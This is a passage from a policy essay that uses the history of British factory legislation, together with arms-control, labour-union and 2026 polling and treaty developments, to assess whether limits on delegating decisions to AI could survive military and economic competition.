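which means when T is more than ten months. A battleship took years to build, in a dockyard that foreign agents could watch. An army that wants to remove the operator's approval from a drone may need only new software, and its enemy may not learn of the change until they fight.

### British factory hours in the First World War

War put Britain's own labor standards under this kind of pressure. In 1914 the army needed far more shells than the factories could make, and the government let munitions plants exceed the legal hours. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel 2014) describes the rules as suspended, and many people at the time thought so too. But employers still had to apply in advance for an order covering specified matters, as William Brace, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in July 1915 (Hansard 1915). He put the number of orders at many thousands. The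 normal legal limit was 60 hours a week, and most orders allowed women and young people no more than seven and a half hours of overtime. The government also lifted a ban on night work for women that Britain had accepted under an international convention.

The Factory Acts had never limited men's hours, but trade unions had their own work rules. In March 1915 union representatives agreed to suspend the rules that restricted output, and the government promised to require munitions contractors to restore them after the war. Weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men.

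The Health of Munition Workers Committee, which the Minister of Munitions appointed in September 1915, investigated whether longer working weeks produced more shells. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917) reprints its main findings for American readers. H. M. Vernon, one of the committee's investigators, compared workers' output before Christmas 1915 with their output the following spring, when they worked shorter weeks.

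| Workers | Hours worked per week | Change in output per hour | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women shaping fuse bodies on lathes | 68.2, then 59.7 | +23% | +8% |
| 27 men cutting screw threads by hand | 61.5, then 55.4 | +22% | +10% |
| 21 women tending semiautomatic machines | 67.4, then 59.3 | +9% | −4% |

The first two groups made more in less time. The women in the third group spent about four-fifths of each operation waiting for the machine, so being rested helped them less. Vernon checked that neither better tools nor growing skill explained the lathe workers' improvement.

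Pencavel reanalyzed 122 weekly averages that Vernon had collected from four groups of workers. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 a week, then more slowly, and peaked at about 63. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week, and for the same total hours, working on Sunday cut the week's output by about 10%. The sample is small, and the workers may have hidden their fatigue out of patriotism. The data also exclude workers who were too ill to come in, which probably makes long hours look better than they were.

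These results suggest that a 60-hour limit barely reduced Britain's shell output. A 48-hour limit would have reduced it somewhat, so the committee had not shown that every labor standard can be kept in wartime without losing output. But the government had relaxed the old limit because it feared falling behind, before anyone had measured what the extra hours produced.

Competition then made the long hours hard to reverse. The committee warned that individual employers often could not cut hours on their own. One reason, Lord Sydenham told the House of Lords in March 1916, was that if only some factories stopped Sunday work, which paid better, men would leave them for factories that kept it. The ministry wrote to all the firms under its control and started dealing separately with those that still worked on Sundays. According to the government's reply in Hansard (1916), 60% of some 2,400 factory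 returns showed no Sunday work. In September 1916 the Home Office put the committee's advice on hours into a general order. The state could also help firms pay for better conditions by letting them use profits that would otherwise have gone in tax, according to a history of women's war work from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

After the war, British employers and unions moved to a 48-hour week by collective agreement, and an act of 1919 obliged employers to restore the suspended union rules for a year. The Second World War followed a similar course. The government permitted longer hours for women and young people in about 15,000 factories, but by May 1947 fewer than 400 still had permission, according to the Minister of Labour (Hansard, 1947).

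Labor standards can survive a military emergency, but it is less clear that limits on delegation to AI would. Long hours failed because people tire, a constraint that doesn't apply to AI systems. An army that stops requiring human approval could gain an advantage that lasts as long as the rivalry does. After a few years, the army might also have too few trained operators to return to the old rule, whereas a munitions factory could restore shorter hours by sending people home earlier.

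### What armies gain by delegating

Speed is the oldest reason for militaries to delegate firing decisions to machines. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and since about 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot at such targets without waiting for a person. If one side's weapons react in a second and the other side's wait ten seconds for approval, the slower side may lose its weapons before the approval comes.

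Delegation also lets a small force operate many weapons. An army that flies 10,000 drones at once needs 10,000 pilots if each drone has its own, but only 200 if each person supervises 50. Countries with few young people or a much larger neighbor have particular reason to want this.

The third reason is that an enemy can jam radio links. A drone that needs its pilot's approval is useless once the link fails, while one that can recognize a target by itself can finish the attack. Both sides in Ukraine also get around jamming by flying drones on long fiber-optic cables. The cable keeps a person in control, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag.

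These gains from delegation are easier to establish for weapons than for a bank's loan decisions, because a side that loses by deciding too slowly finds out at once. But they don't show that delegation helps with every military decision, since a decision to start a war, or to strike a target that will still be there tomorrow, rarely has to be made in a second.

### The military value of human control

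An army also has selfish reasons to keep people in charge. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had mistaken both aircraft for missiles. Its operators had little time to question the result and had learned to trust the system, so their review was close to nominal. A more careful human check might have saved the aircraft.

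In September 1983, a Soviet warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. An automated system that passed the warning on as genuine could have helped start a nuclear war. But people also make fatal mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after misreading data that showed the plane climbing. Better software with more authority might have prevented the attack.

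Machines on both sides can also react to each other faster than their governments can intervene. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a war game at RAND, an American research organization, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game is weak evidence about real wars, but the mechanism is plausible. A pause for human judgment gives each side time to find out whether the other meant to attack.

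A state needs no treaty to keep human control where that control prevents its own losses, because it gains nothing by giving it up. As with the bank's loan reviewers, this reason for keeping control weakens once the systems make fewer mistakes, but two reliable systems could still escalate against each other.

### Inspection and secrecy

Even states that would both prefer restraint may be unable to check on each other safely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same. But inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal where the weapons are, how well they work and how to destroy them. Agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can reassure one side without endangering the other. Often no such level exists, so both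 sides keep arming although both would be better off if they stopped.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the interwar great powers, the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's government had reason to fear that whatever UN inspectors learned about its military sites would help the United States bomb them.

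Autonomous weapons seem to fit the theory well. An inspector would probably have to study a drone's software to find out whether it can attack without approval. The same study might reveal how the drone recognizes targets, and so how to fool it. The owner could also change the software after the inspector left. It is hard to tell who really made a decision even inside a bank, which has to open its files to a regulator, and harder inside an enemy's army, which has no such duty.

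Some limits would need less inspection. For instance, states could agree to keep autonomous weapons out of a border area, where each could watch for launches from its own side. But such an agreement would limit where the weapons operate without settling who decides when they fire.

### How a growth gap compounds

Limits on civilian delegation can weaken a state militarily as well, because the economy pays for its army. How much they weaken it depends largely on whether they reduce output once or slow growth. A one-time 10% loss of output leaves the country 10% behind its rival, while slower growth puts it further behind every year.

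Suppose that two economies start at the same size, and that the one with strict limits grows by 2% a year and the one without them by 5%. After t years, the size of the slower economy relative to the faster one is

(1.02 / 1.05)^t

which comes to 75% after ten years, 56% after 20 and 42% after 30. If the faster-growing state spends 3% of its output on defense, the slower one has to spend about 5.4% to match it after 20 years.

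The assumed gap of three percentage points is large. If people kept only the gravest decisions and growth fell from 5% to 4.9%, the economy would still be 98% as large as its rival's after 20 years. A smaller economy also doesn't mean certain defeat. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons for decades with an economy perhaps half as large, though this was a heavy burden on its people. A country that sees it is falling behind can also repeal the limit, which makes the limit less dangerous to adopt but less likely to last.

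### Where limits stood in late 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular non-nuclear arms. Many governments want a binding agreement. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the convention's review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Le Poidevin (2026) had already reported in September that the US and Russia might prevent an agreement, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

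The conference ended on 21 November without a decision to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A late draft would instead have had them "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions, and that both had been removed by 3:30 a.m. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News reports the same outcome.

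When a treaty requires consensus, any competing state can block limits on itself. Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act against the wishes of many mill owners, which it could hardly have done if each owner had needed to consent. The states that want a treaty could adopt one by majority vote in another forum, but it would not bind the powers that stayed out.

American policy allows weapons that choose their own targets. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The rules in the munitions factories of 1915 also came with a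 procedure for relaxing them when the pressure was greatest.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China agreed on one narrow limit, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provides for no inspections or penalties. It may hold anyway, because neither government has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war.

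The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched with five other countries and ten companies on 9 November 2026, covers AI more broadly. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States and China, the two states whose rivalry matters most, did not, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest competitors of the companies that joined.

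### Weapons that states gave up

States have nevertheless given up weapons they could have used. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors into missile sites. Secrecy therefore does not always prevent arms control. But missiles are large and easy to count, and both countries kept other nuclear weapons that could reach many of the same targets. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

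President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, and secretly built a huge biological weapons program. The United States still complied because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and doubted that biological weapons would be of much use in war. A state can restrain itself alone when it expects to gain little from cheating.

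In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to depend on such lasers. Armies are already further along in adopting autonomous weapons. ABC News cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

The ban on antipersonnel landmines is perhaps the closest precedent, because mines are cheap and useful and, once laid, explode without anyone deciding to kill a particular person. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. They had kept the ban for years while they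 felt fairly safe. Autonomous drones would probably appeal to them as mines do, because both let a small army hold off a larger one.

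## Who demands the limits: factory workers, unions and the public

A government that feels threatened can easily drop a limit that nobody at home defends. British unions got their suspended work rules back after the First World War partly because they had won a promise from the government in 1915 and had enough members to hold it to that promise. Earlier, though, Parliament had passed the factory acts of 1833 to 1850 when most factory workers could not vote. This history fits poorly with a common objection to using factory law as a model for AI, which is that labor standards had an organized constituency with votes and delegation limits have none.

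### Factory laws before the factory vote

The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote in towns mainly to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year in rent. Women and everyone under 21, together about three-quarters of the population, could not vote whatever property they occupied. Spychal (2026) calculates in *How many people could vote in the UK* that at most 16.6% of the country's adult men were on the register at the 1847 general election, a few weeks after the Ten Hours Act became law. Some men were registered in several constituencies, so the true share was probably nearer 15%.

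Rents were low in many industrial towns, so fewer men there qualified as £10 householders. In Stoke, a pottery town, at most 9% of men did, compared with 25% in the London borough of Lambeth. The Open University's *Parliamentary reform* notes that the vast majority of working-class men in industrial towns still could not vote after 1832.

| Reform | Who could vote afterwards | Factory laws that followed |
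|---|---|---|
| 1832 | About one man in six, by property | 1833, 1844, 1847, 1850 |
| 1867 | Also most male heads of household in towns | 1874, 1878 |
| 1884 | About 60% of men | 1891, 1901 |
| 1918 | All men over 21 and some women | 1919 (restoring union work rules) |

The reference entry *Reform Acts* reports that the 1867 reform added 938,000 voters to an electorate of 1,056,000. Secret ballots began in 1872, according to the UK Parliament's history of the franchise. Before then, an employer could find out how his workers had voted. Many mill workers who lived outside the parliamentary towns could not vote until 1884, and women, whose hours the factory acts limited directly, could not vote until 1918 or 1928.

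### The coalition behind the Ten Hours Act

Workers who could not vote organized through Short Time Committees, local groups that campaigned for a ten-hour day. By early 1833 there were 26 of them, nearly all in Yorkshire and Lancashire, according to Spartacus Educational's *Short Time Committees*. According to the Peel Web, a history site, the committees copied the Methodist circuit, a network of linked congregations in which many members had learned to run meetings. Much of their money came from Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent, who bankrupted himself and went to prison for debt.

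The committees also needed allies in Parliament. In March 1832 Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, proposed a ten-hour limit for textile workers under 18 and then chaired an inquiry into his own bill. The inquiry heard 89 witnesses, about half of them workers whom the committees had helped to choose. Some of these workers lost their jobs for testifying. In early 1833 newspapers printed the witnesses' accounts of exhausted and beaten children, which horrified the public.

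By then Sadler was out of Parliament. He had stood in Leeds, a textile town that had just gained its own seats, and lost to Thomas Macaulay, who called the ten-hour plan a "quack medicine" that would drive trade abroad. Sadler was the mill hands' best-known champion, but few of them belonged to the town's new electorate, which included employers and shopkeepers. Factory hours were not the only issue in the election.

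Sadler's inquiry had heard only one side, and the Commons voted for a second inquiry, which took evidence on oath. The new commission found less cruelty than Sadler's witnesses had described but agreed that long hours were damaging children's health. It recommended an eight-hour day for children under 13 and hoped that mills would employ them in two shifts, so that the mills could run for 16 hours. The workers had instead wanted a limit on children's hours that would stop the machines and so shorten the day for everyone. The act of 1833 largely followed the commission.

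The ten-hour day took another 14 years. In 1844 the Commons voted on hours for women and young people, rejecting a twelve-hour limit by 186 votes to 183 and then a ten-hour limit by 188 to 181. Both main parties were split. The government then introduced a new bill and secured the twelve-hour limit it wanted. In 1847 John Fielden, a Liberal MP who owned cotton mills, carried the Ten Hours Act with large majorities. The Peel Web's account of its passage lists Tories, Liberals, clergymen and several manufacturers among the campaigners.

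Many Tory landowners had their own reasons to help. Manufacturers had led the campaign against the tariffs on imported grain, which had kept farm rents high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Slack trade also helped, because many mills were already running short hours. The workers supplied the organization and the evidence, but they won when a quarrel between landowners and manufacturers gave them enough votes in the Commons.

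They could also apply pressure without voting. In 1843 a government factory bill proposed schools for factory children, controlled by the Church of England. Opponents collected more than two million signatures, about twice the number of voters in the country, and ministers withdrew the school clauses. The dispute was about religion rather than working hours, and some people surely signed more than once, but the withdrawal shows that governments paid attention to people who had no vote.

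### How hours became an election issue

In May 1874, A. J. Mundella, a Liberal MP and manufacturer, told the Commons that factory hours had become "a test question in many constituencies," especially in the manufacturing districts. He was promoting his own bill, so he had reason to stress its popularity. According to the UK Parliament's record of the debate, he also said that factory law no longer set landowners against manufacturers and Tories against Whigs, as it once had. Candidates in mill towns now faced spinners and weavers who could vote in secret.

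Some employers had changed sides as well. Hugh Mason, a mill owner in Ashton, cut his workers' week from 60 hours to 58, and other manufacturers hooted him off the Manchester Exchange. Several then had to make the same cut. A Yorkshire deputation with as many employers as workers asked Mundella for shorter hours. He proposed a 54-hour week, but the Conservative government passed its own act setting it at 56½.

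So votes did more to extend and protect factory law than to create it. A first limit on delegation might not need a mass of voters either, if it had committed allies and evidence as shocking as Sadler's. Such evidence occasionally appears. In the Netherlands, tax officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over this in 2021. But this kind of harm comes from bad decisions. If software decides well and people only lose their say, no inquiry will hear testimony as shocking as the mill children's.

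### Why some working families opposed a ban

Factory workers disagreed about labor limits. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2003) uses a model to explain why parents in some countries support a ban on child labor while parents in similar countries oppose it.

Children in the model do the same kind of work as unskilled adults, so a ban makes unskilled labor scarcer and raises the adult wage. It also takes away what a family's own children earn. Parents choose early on, and permanently, between a small family and a large one. A child who goes to school has a 40% chance of becoming a skilled worker, compared with 5% for a child who works.

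Each household has one parent, and a child earns a tenth of an unskilled adult's wage. Suppose this wage is 100 without a ban and 115 with one (the 15% rise is illustrative). A parent with three working children has a household income of 130 without the ban and 115 with it, and so opposes the ban. A parent whose only child is at school has an income of 100 without the ban and 115 with it, and so supports it. Ignoring school fees and the children's later careers, a family with n working children gains only if the ban raises the adult wage by more than n × 10%.

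Child labor laws can persist because they affect how many children parents have. Where child labor is legal, unskilled parents expect their children to earn money, so they have large families and then depend on those earnings. Where it is illegal, they have small families and little reason to want the law repealed. Both situations are stable when the labor market value of skill is in a middle range, so two countries with the same technology can keep opposite laws, each with majority support.

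In the model, a rise in skilled workers' pay breaks the deadlock. Young parents start to have fewer children and send them to school, while older parents still have large families and oppose a ban on child labor. In a simulation based roughly on nineteenth-century Britain, with six-year periods, young unskilled parents make this switch in the fifth period. By the seventh, parents with small families are a majority and vote for the ban. Without it, 60 to 80% of children would have continued working.

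The history supports parts of this. In Lancashire, working-class parents were among the most persistent defenders of child labor, which embarrassed union leaders. Skilled pay rose relative to unskilled pay until about 1850, although economic historians dispute how much, and families became smaller as restrictions spread. Doepke and Zilibotti also find that child labor and large families are correlated across 125 countries between 1960 and 1990, but this does not show which causes the other.

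The model fits the later laws better than the first one. It assumes that a majority vote decides whether to ban child labor, which was not how Britain made laws in 1833, and Doepke and Zilibotti acknowledge that humanitarian groups did much of the early campaigning. They respond that unions could win laws through strikes and public campaigns before most workers could vote. They also show that factory owners might come to accept a ban, because schooling would give them the skilled workers that newer technology required.

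### Whether workers who compete with AI would act alike

A translator who competes with software resembles the unskilled adult who competes with children for work. A rule that reserved some translation for people would raise her pay. But if she has built a business on translating three times as many pages with AI, the same rule could cost her more than it brings in. Her vote would depend on how much of her income already comes from AI, much as the mill parent's depended on the number of working children.

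American unions are divided over AI. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, report that some unions want stronger protections for workers, while the building trades already profit from the construction of data centers. Limits on AI could reduce the income of an electrician who expects years of such work, just as limits on child labor could reduce the income of a parent with three working children. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, finds that many unions see reasons to back the industry despite predictions of job losses. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, describes rank-and-file resistance to union leaders who have embraced the technology.

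The model also suggests that timing matters. If a country limits delegation early, banks keep hiring and training loan officers, who later have careers to defend. If it waits until banks have stopped training them, fewer of the people most likely to support a limit will be left. Both choices are easier to reverse than having a child, although experienced officers would be hard to replace.

In the model, workers turned against child labor because technology made education more valuable, and technology also gave factory owners a reason to go along. AI that replaces skilled workers could have the opposite effect by making training less valuable. Fewer people would then have a skilled job to protect, and employers would have less reason to pay for training.

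### What a strike can still achieve

Strikes gave unions influence that did not depend on the vote, but a strike works by withholding labor that the employer needs. Suppose a firm takes in 100 a day and pays 60 in wages. If everyone walks out, it loses 100 in sales but saves 60 in wages, so it is 40 a day worse off. If software can keep up 30% of sales during the strike at almost no cost, the firm is only 10 a day worse off. At 40%, the strike costs it nothing, so the workers lose their leverage well before software can do the whole job.

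By the same arithmetic, a firm in that position would gain nothing by employing them at those wages. A few workers could still become more powerful than before. If a largely automated port cannot run without 50 technicians, those 50 can stop it. But their interests may differ from those of the workers the machines replaced.

Recent strikes show what workers can win while employers still need them. American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. In the settlement, the studios agreed not to count AI-written text as a writer's work when assigning pay and credit, and not to force writers to use AI. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024 and then won a contract that restricts automated port equipment. The writers' settlement does more to protect their pay and credit than to reserve writing for people, but it comes closer to limiting delegation than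 most laws do.

Both groups have strong unions, which is unusual in the United States. In 2024 about 6% of private-sector employees there belonged to a union, and the share was far lower in finance and in professional and technical services, where much of the work is the reading, writing and calculating that AI does best. A factory also brought hundreds of people with the same complaint together in one building. Loan officers in separate branches, or freelancers who never meet, find it harder to organize.

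Some policy groups want to repair this weakness by law. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief in a series produced with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, argues that as employers adopt AI, workers need power to counterbalance theirs. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* looks at sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry, and at boards that set standards for it. An industry-wide agreement would work like a labor standard, but Congress would probably have to change labor law first, and that requires the political strength the proposals are meant to create.

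### A large group with small stakes

Delegation to AI may harm nearly everyone, but too slightly for any one person to campaign for limits. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why large groups struggle to act on a shared interest. When a law benefits a large group, each member gains whether or not they helped to win it, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. The group may then do much less than its shared interest would justify. A small group in which each member has a lot at stake organizes more easily.

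Suppose a delegation limit would be worth $100 a year to each of 100 million people and cost each of five companies $1 billion a year. The public would gain $10 billion a year and the companies would lose $5 billion. Yet a citizen who gives $50 to the campaign for the limit hardly changes its chances, and will get the $100 a year if the limit passes whether or not they gave. If a company spends $10 million on lobbying and this makes the limit two percentage points less likely to pass, it saves $20 million a year on average.

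Olson's account also helps to explain how the factory movement managed to organize. Its committees were small and local, so members knew who had turned up, and Oastler was willing to make sacrifices that no ordinary member would. Unions later offered benefits only to members, such as strike pay. Olson thought such benefits were essential for holding a large group together. A campaign against delegation could borrow some of these methods, but it would have more difficulty reproducing the shared workplace or the injury that every member felt each evening.

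Convenience further weakens the demand for limits on delegating to AI. A mill child gained little from the fourteenth hour of work, but a customer who loses the right to a human decision on a loan may also get the loan in a minute. Many people would accept that trade every time and still regret its eventual results. They could still sincerely want a limit, since a person can use a service while wanting rules for everyone who provides it.

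Large groups do sometimes win, as when the United States passed strict clean air laws in 1970, although the benefits were spread over the whole population and the costs fell on a few industries. Public anger was high, politicians competed for the credit, and a few committed organizations kept up the pressure. So Olson's argument gives a reason to expect too little demand for limits on delegation, but it does not rule out such limits.

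### Governments that live on AI revenue

Officials might also have less reason to respond to the remaining demand. In the 1840s the British government raised most of its revenue from duties on goods such as tea, sugar and spirits, which working people bought with their wages. Today the US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, most of which fall on pay. Governments funded this way lose money when their people are sick, untrained or out of work.

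Political scientists have long argued that oil weakens this tie. A ruler who can sell oil needs little tax from citizens and can buy off some opponents and pay soldiers to suppress others. In a 2001 comparison of 113 countries, Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, governments might resemble oil states in this respect.

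Suppose that a delegation limit reduces the taxes that AI companies pay by a tenth. If those taxes make up 20% of government revenue, the limit costs the government 2% of its revenue. If they make up 80%, it costs 8%, and the finance ministry becomes a natural opponent of the limit. Many people favor a tax on AI as a way to share the wealth, but it could give the state a financial stake in the business it is supposed to restrain.

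But the evidence from oil is contested. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic than they would otherwise have been. Norway kept the strong democratic institutions it had before it found oil. Elected politicians still fear pensioners, who pay little tax on wages. The oil-state argument is therefore most worrying where elections are already weak, or where AI also removes the state's need for soldiers and clerks, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

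### Polls, ballots and bills in 2026

The American public seems to favor limits. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% held that view, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

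Most frequent users of AI want limits on it too, which counts against the idea that people won't ask for limits on a technology they find convenient. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they love the technology. The share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

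But people can agree with a goal in a survey without giving anything up, and neither poll asked whether they would wait longer or pay more for a loan so that a person could decide. On Navigator's list, AI also remained far behind inflation, which 61% chose. Voters who want limits have no obvious party to turn to, since 39% in Labow's survey trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

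The elections of November 2026 showed a similar pattern. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1%. Labor standards mattered far more to voters in the mill towns of 1874. Yet opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and support for restrictions differed little between Democrats and Republicans. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

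Data centers are the kind of target Olson's argument would predict. Each stands in one place, neighbors worry about its use of water and power, and a few thousand of them can vote it down. Mills reports that some people in focus groups also objected to "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and that a campaign adviser heard voters complain that the world was slipping out of their control. So the votes may express some of the wider unease about AI, but they don't limit what anyone delegates to it. A bank can still use software running in another state to refuse a loan in a town that has banned data centers.

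Political funding was concentrated, as Olson would expect, but it did not determine the results. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that favors light regulation, started with about $100 million from technology investors and executives. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network's groups spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores in a New York primary. He also lost, though the winner had campaigned on AI safety too.

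Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. The factory movement also took help from manufacturers, and owning mills did not make Fielden a less effective sponsor of the Ten Hours Act. But a campaign that relies on an AI company may ask for rules the company can accept, like safety tests for new models, before it asks for limits on what customers do with those models.

The bills and proposals of late 2026 mostly stay within that range. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for an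 international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

The two American proposals would regulate the development of powerful systems, and neither is law. Neither they nor Burnham's principle yet specifies which decisions a person has to make in a bank, hospital or ministry. Burnham's principle could become such a rule, but an agreement that humans "always" keep control would first have to define control in a country where software already decides many routine applications.

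### What organized workers have won

Workers have made the most progress on decisions that affect their own jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, gives them a formal role that they lack in most legislatures. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's annual conference, so workers hold a quarter of the votes. On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193. It covers companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, that use automated systems to organize paid work, and protects both employees and the self-employed.

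Three of its articles deal with automated decisions. Under Article 13, before people start work, a platform must tell them and their representatives that it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions about it. The platform must also say how far those systems affect working conditions and access to work. Article 14 obliges governments to ensure that platforms use the systems responsibly, in line with basic labor rights such as freedom of association and protection from discrimination.

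Article 15 applies after software has produced a decision. Workers can request a written explanation of any significant decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work, and platforms must provide it without unreasonable delay. Workers can also get a review, "as appropriate," if the decision withholds money due to them, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

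Under the convention, a platform's software may close a courier's account without anyone seeing the decision. The platform has to explain the decision in writing and review it with some human involvement only if the courier asks. The convention does not require a person to make the final decision or to have the power to reverse the first one. If the software only offers her fewer deliveries, she may be entitled to an explanation on request, but not to a review.

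Even these rights depend on governments, because the convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before June 2027. After consulting employers and unions, a country may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where it finds substantial special problems. Organized workers have had a real but modest success, turning a complaint about automated management into an international standard that still allows the automation.

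### The European directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a person, not software, to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must give the people who oversee their automated systems the training and authority to override those systems, and may not punish them for doing so. Workers can also demand an explanation and a review, and the platform normally has two weeks to answer.

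| | Convention No. 193 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software may close an account | Yes, with review on request | No, a person has to decide |
| Explanation | In writing, on request | In writing for serious decisions, without a request |
| When it binds | After ratification and entry into force | Through national law, due by 2 December 2026 |

The rule on closing accounts is a true delegation limit. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until their own country does so, workers generally have no claim under the directive against a private company, so a courier in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the protection.

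Both sets of rules apply to platforms, but software now manages people in ordinary companies too. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a survey of 6,047 managers in which 90% of those in the United States, and 79% on average in the European countries covered, worked for firms that use at least one such tool. It argues that the convention could serve as a model for these workplaces, because a warehouse worker dismissed by software needs an explanation as much as a courier does. Following that model would cover far more people, but still only in disputes about their own work.

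A loan officer could therefore gain the right to challenge her own dismissal by an automated system, while the borrowers whose files she used to read gained nothing. European data protection law gives borrowers some protection by restricting significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But a bank may argue that an officer's signature takes the decision outside that rule, even if the officer only approved what the software recommended. The borrower's protection then depends on evidence of how much the officer really decided.

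## Detecting violations: factory hours and automated decisions

A borrower who wants to show that a loan officer only signed what the software recommended has to prove something about the officer's thinking. The first British factory inspectors also had trouble establishing violations, though critics of the factory comparison often say that labor inspectors never had this problem because anyone can see a child at a machine. The law limited children's ages and hours, and inspectors who saw a child working often could not find out how old the child was or how long the child had been working.

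### Informers and lost minutes

Before 1833 the law relied on magistrates and informers. According to *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911), an informer could collect half the fine, £5 or £10, which was a large sum for a mill worker. But outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could inform, and those who did lost their jobs and could not find others in the district. Many adult workers also gained from the breaches. In seventy Lancashire mills, other workers, not the owner, hired about half of the workers under eighteen, and a spinner who sent his young assistants home on time produced less yarn.

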